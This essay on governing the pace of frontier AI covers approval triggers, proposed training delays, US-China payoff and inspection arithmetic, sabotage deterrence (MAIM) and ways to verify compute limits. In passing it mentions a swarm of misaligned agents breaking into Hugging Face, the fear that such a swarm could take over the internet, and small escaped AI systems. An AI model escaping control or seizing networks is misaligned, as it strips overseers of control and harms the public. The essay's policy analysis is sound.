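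Simple events might make better triggers. A company would know, for example, whether it had let an AI system start a large training run without a person's approval. National Law Review suggests requiring documented human approval before a model may modify itself or build its successor, and naming a senior person who is responsible for what the system does. Legislators could also require licensing, so that a company has to wait if the regulator is slow. Under a law that only allows officials to intervene, a slow regulator would act too late to protect the public. However, licensing would also delay harmless and useful models.

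### Speed limits

The most direct of these measures is to limit the growth of AI's capabilities. In November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help train future ones, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Researchers would use the time to test the model and improve security.

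Such a wait would lengthen each round of the self-improvement loop. Based on the earlier figures for the accelerating loop, a 90-day wait might add nine or ten months to the time nine doublings take, whether each round would otherwise be almost instant or take three months because of training. That would be valuable time for safety work, but the loop would still accelerate. Companies could also keep improving the tools around their older models while they waited.

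Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence permanently, thinks slowing AI development is not enough. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable.

The SAFE AI Act would allow limits either on a model's capabilities or on what goes into developing it, such as compute. Compute is easier to measure, but a cap on the size of training runs could miss a software-driven intelligence explosion. Inspectors would also have to check how much compute a company used to run AI systems that do research.

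### Who benefits from the power to stop

Powers like these could do serious harm if misused. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed law might let a government slow research at every company except one it favoured. In an accelerating loop, even a short halt could be decisive. Progress in the 17-month example is fastest in the last three months, so stopping every other company for those months could give the favoured company a lead that its rivals might never make up.

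A government could favor one AI company over others without openly saying so. An executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give federal agencies up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before wider release, and gives the agencies a say in which partners see those models early. Compliance is voluntary, but Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, said such moves could open the way to punishing companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, which reports his remark, cites the Defense Department's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

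Companies might also use safety rules against their competitors. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute says in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many of the leading companies' concerns are sincere, but that cheaper open-weight models threaten their business too. Companies can lobby for weaker rules as well. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to legislators was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. Six weeks later, Amodei publicly called for stronger measures.

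Legislators could reduce the danger of favouritism by publishing the triggers in advance, applying them to every company whose AI exceeds a certain level of capability, and making each emergency order expire unless a court or Congress renewed it. Chan and colleagues also want citizens' groups to have capable AI to detect and challenge unlawful uses of AI. But the more closely a law limits officials' discretion, the harder it becomes for them to respond to a danger that its drafters didn't foresee. Automatic triggers, which limit favouritism, also leave officials little room to use their judgement when a measurement is wrong.

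## Could governments agree to slow AI development and check that others do?

A U.S. law limiting the pace of AI development would bind only American companies, so Congress has to consider what Chinese companies would do in the meantime. Chinese officials face the same question about American companies. The two governments could agree to slow down together, but each would want proof that the other had done so.

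### Why a short lead could be decisive

A company three months ahead of its competitors usually earns some extra money until they catch up. But near the end of the accelerating loop worked out earlier, a country three months behind would face software about 14 times better than its own.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of advantage that such a lead could bring. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower others while leaving their nuclear deterrents intact, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecks power grids. A country with a "strategic monopoly" could overcome the deterrents as well. Nuclear deterrence depends partly on submarines that an enemy can't find, so AI that could locate every submarine would undermine it. Nobody knows whether AI will be able to do this, but a government might not want to wait to find out.

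The leading country would also be at risk, because a rival that expected to lose might attack while it still could. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

Lee, in *Why the U.S. and China can’t hit the brakes on AI*, describes the two countries' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. The scores below are invented, with higher numbers better for the state concerned:

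| | State B pauses | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| State A pauses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| State A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paused.

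Inspections can change this. Suppose both states promise to pause, and inspectors have a probability d of catching a secret racer in time. If they catch one, the other state starts racing too, and both get 1. Cheating on an honest partner is then worth:

4(1 − d) + d = 4 − 3d

This is less than 3, the reward for keeping the promise, if d is above one-third.

A state might still break its promise because it expected its partner to cheat. If p is the probability it gives to its partner staying honest, pausing is the better choice when:

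p > (1 − d) ÷ 2d

If the chance of catching a cheat is 50%, each state has to be at least 50% confident in the other, but if the chance is 80%, 12.5% confidence is enough. So two governments that trust each other very little could still keep an agreement if the inspections were good. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) makes a similar case for a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

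A fast takeoff makes an agreement to slow AI development harder to sustain because it increases the reward for winning the race alone and gives inspectors less time to catch cheating. If that reward were 10 instead of 4, inspectors would need a better than 78% chance of catching a cheat.

The table also assumes that the winner stays in control of its AI. If a state racing alone had a one-in-four chance of losing control, and that outcome was worth 0 to everyone, its expected score would fall from 4 to 3. It would then gain nothing by racing while the other paused. Governments' willingness to slow down therefore depends partly on how seriously they take loss of control. President Trump's public view is closer to the original table. In September he said, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," and added that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign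 ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think that threats could restrain the race without any treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. It would work like this:

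1. States spy on one another's AI projects.
2. If one state appears to be making a bid for dominance, its rivals sabotage the project. They might start with secret cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and could go as far as bombing data centres.
3. Every state expects this response, so none makes the attempt.

States would have a motive to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project whether they expected it to succeed or fail. A superintelligence under one state's control would threaten the others, and one that nobody controlled would threaten everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the situation of the leading AI powers. To make it more stable, they want states to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside the centres.

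The comparison with nuclear deterrence has a serious weakness. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to act before anything has happened, based on its own interpretation of intelligence reports. AI research has no obvious equivalent of a missile launch, and a software-driven explosion could begin in a data centre without any visible change outside. In the accelerating loop, the last three doublings take about two months, so a government relying on two-month-old reports at that point would underestimate its rival's software eightfold.

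Sabotage might also fail to stop a project for long. A company could restore a saved copy of its model and carry on in another data centre, unless the attackers had left too few chips to run it. Bombing data centres would cause more lasting damage, but an attack on a nuclear-armed country could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent. A state that feared sabotage might hide its work or rush to finish it.

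MAIM does have the advantage of not requiring a signed agreement. If states are going to consider sabotage anyway, they would be safer knowing what their rivals are doing than guessing. A negotiated slowdown would need much the same openness.

### Slowing down together

In June 2026 Anthropic said that a credible pause in AI development would have to involve the leading companies in several countries, under an agreement that specified what would trigger the pause, what would end it and who would settle disputes. Anthropic expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A company could stop immediately on its own, but this would mainly change which company was in front.

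Support grew over the summer. On 28 July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request, according to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026).

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and called on the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons. AI was advancing drastically faster because it was helping to build its successors, and the break-in at Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps:

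1. Each company gives independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei saw little point in a pause when others proposed one in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

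Amodei's competitors mostly agreed with him. Altman promised to let in independent evaluators, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* pointed out that competition authorities might not allow companies to coordinate their pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Amodei's company was winning the race and questioned whether the industry should police itself at all.

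Trump was less receptive. According to Lagardien (2026), in *China can reel in the runaway world and rogue behaviour of AI*, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Two weeks later he signed the voluntary White House accord with the companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

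At the end of November Anthropic, acting alone, postponed the main training run for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, but continued its smaller research projects. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company will also test waiting 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making the next one more capable. These delays are far shorter than the year or two that Amodei thinks would make a large difference.

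### Would China slow down too?

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that an American slowdown is less likely than it seems to let China take the lead, which is the usual objection to slowing down. The article puts Chinese developers six or seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work. Followers can distill stronger models and use methods that others have already proved, so Chinese companies would have less to learn from if American companies slowed down. The United States might therefore be able to regulate its companies without an agreement with China.

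How long it could do so depends on the size of its lead. If American companies halved their pace while Chinese companies kept theirs, a six-month lead would last a year. A three-month lead, which is closer to Raschka's figures for public models, would last six months. Lee thinks China has nearly caught up, citing Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the best American model led by only 2.7% in March 2026. But a small gap in test scores can correspond to a longer gap in time, so that figure doesn't establish how many months China is behind.

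Lee also sees a domestic reason for China to slow down. Its government wants social stability, which AI could threaten by hacking state institutions or spreading disinformation. If Lee is right, China's leaders might accept some limits whatever the United States did. But limits meant to prevent unrest might not stop a secret AI race.

### Banning superintelligence

Others want governments to prohibit superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing it until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. The American bill from Sanders and Casar would impose a permanent ban.

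Hours after Amodei's November essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

A ban or cap on intelligence would be hard to enforce directly, because developers can't fully predict how capable a model will be before they train it. A company could break the law by accident. Regulators would probably have to limit something they could measure in advance, such as compute, but such a limit might also block useful systems that pose little danger. A complete ban on large training runs would be easier to check than a limit on the pace of development, because a single large run would prove a violation.

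In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives three reasons for opposing a pause: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, people would lose its benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that the first reason applies only if some countries don't pause. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone.

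Other sceptics doubt that everyone would join. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that governments won't restrain a technology they associate with survival and military advantage, because they don't trust one another to do the same. This is a strong objection to a pause that relies on promises, but the payoffs above show that good inspections can make up for a lot of missing trust.

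### What inspectors could see

The easiest things to check are large and physical. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so governments could record where each batch went. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest tracking shipments and inventories, and adding location-reporting features to chips. Large data centres are hard to hide. At the earlier estimate of 2 kilowatts per chip, a million chips would draw 2 gigawatts, about as much as two large nuclear reactors produce. Satellites can photograph the buildings and their cooling equipment.

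Next, inspectors would have to find out what the chips were doing. From outside, a data centre training a forbidden model may look much like one answering customers' questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to tell the difference without exposing a company's secrets. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers.

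Having several methods helps because a government that cheats has to evade all of them. If each of the six had a 50% chance of catching a violation, and they were independent, together they would catch about 98% of violations. The three that rely on people would catch 87.5% by themselves, which is well above the thresholds in the payoff example. In practice the methods wouldn't be fully independent, because a government that could frighten whistleblowers into silence could probably also mislead interviewers.

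Some methods could be set up sooner than others. Auditors could start as soon as governments and companies let them in, and AI Frontiers argues that giving them full access would be enough to verify a slowdown without futuristic technology. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative similarly found that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances. But Baker and colleagues warn that many of the technical tools have yet to be built or thoroughly tested.

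Chip features would take longest, because they would have to be added to new designs and then spread as companies bought new chips. If the world's AI computing capacity kept doubling every seven months, chips with the features would make up half of it seven months after they became standard, and about 90% after two years. A pause that reduced chip purchases would slow their spread.

Even the simplest method will probably meet resistance from AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both promised independent evaluators employee-like access, but TheZvi reports that they haven't fully provided it, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. The companies would presumably be even more reluctant to admit inspectors from a rival country.

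### What inspectors could miss

Software progress leaves few traces. A better training method might be a few pages of code, which a researcher could memorize and take elsewhere. Inspectors could see that a company had stopped its largest training runs without knowing whether small experiments were still producing better algorithms.

Those algorithms would gradually undermine a limit on compute. Suppose an agreement prohibits training runs above a certain size, and training a model with a forbidden ability takes 100,000 chips. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, as it has recently, developers could train such a model with about 11,000 chips after two years and about 1,200 after four. The power needed would fall over those four years from 200 megawatts to about 2.5, which is much easier to hide. An agreement would have to keep lowering its compute limit, or slow this improvement by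 restricting research experiments as well as large training runs.

Anthropic compares the problem with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987. The treaty banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. For 13 years, each side also kept inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants to check any departing vehicle large enough to hold a banned missile.

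Inspectors could count and measure the missiles covered by the INF Treaty, but the weights of a large model fit on a portable drive, and the chips that trained it have many lawful uses. Anthropic says that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and that such inspection systems, and the trust behind them, took decades to build. The INF talks lasted about six years. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile.

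An AI agreement could be useful without detecting every violation, because a secret project with 1,200 chips would make slow progress, as would a small escaped AI system. The danger would be greater if a small project obtained a model already close to the agreement's limit, so security at the leading companies would matter as much as inspections.

### Where the talks stand

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but not to slow it down. In November 2024 they agreed that AI should not make decisions about nuclear weapons, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). At their Washington summit in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of what they agreed to call "super intelligence", and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November,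 according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

A hotline could help in an emergency. If AI agents from one country attacked computers in the other, officials could explain that nobody had ordered it. But it wouldn't let either side check what the other is developing. In GZERO Media's *The world isn't governing AI fast enough* (2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer says neither the US nor China is willing to slow down. Their leaders differ in tone, though. Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said it should develop under human control, according to UNN's *China and the US will open an "AI communication channel"* (2026).

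Wider talks have produced institutions without much power. The United Nations General Assembly agreed in August 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on governing it, but neither can give orders to governments or companies. China has launched a World AI Cooperation Organization with 38 member countries. Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA* (2026) says the organization concentrates on helping developing countries use AI.

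Countries without leading AI companies could jointly put pressure on those companies by setting conditions for selling in their markets. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal for countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to require safety tests and independent audits of any company that wants to sell AI there. More than 30 political leaders have backed greater coordination and an international AI agency. The next global AI summit is due in Geneva in June 2027.

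### A standards body instead of a treaty

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin initiative, sees little hope of a binding treaty on the pace of AI for now. In *Foreign Affairs*, he proposes an international body that would set safety standards for member countries to write into their own laws (Trager, 2026). The body would publicly identify which countries did and didn't meet them. The standards could, for instance, allow recursive self-improvement only under strict supervision and in a form that people could stop.

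His main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which combats money laundering. The G7 countries created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It assesses whether countries have adequate laws and regulators, rather than inspecting banks itself, and puts countries that fall short on a grey list or a black list. Banks then become wary of doing business there, because mistakes could bring enormous fines. FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 countries and territories have promised to follow its standards. It adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

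The AI body's members would agree to trade advanced AI technology only with countries that met its standards. This could give medium-sized countries considerable influence. The Netherlands, for example, could withhold the machines that print advanced chips, and South Korea could withhold memory chips. The body could monitor compliance using data from the companies that supply computing power and information that leading developers agreed to share. Trager thinks countries could set it up within months, and that the United States and China would probably join if their trading partners did.

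Such a body would avoid the hardest problems of verification, since anyone can read a country's laws. But a country can pass a good law and fail to enforce it, or exempt a secret military project. Trade restrictions would also be a weaker threat against the United States or China than against a small country that depends on foreign banks. Dutch and South Korean companies would lose some of their best customers, and their governments would risk retaliation. The body would be most useful for raising standards in countries that wanted to cooperate, and would offer much less protection against a government that believed it was a few months from a decisive lead.
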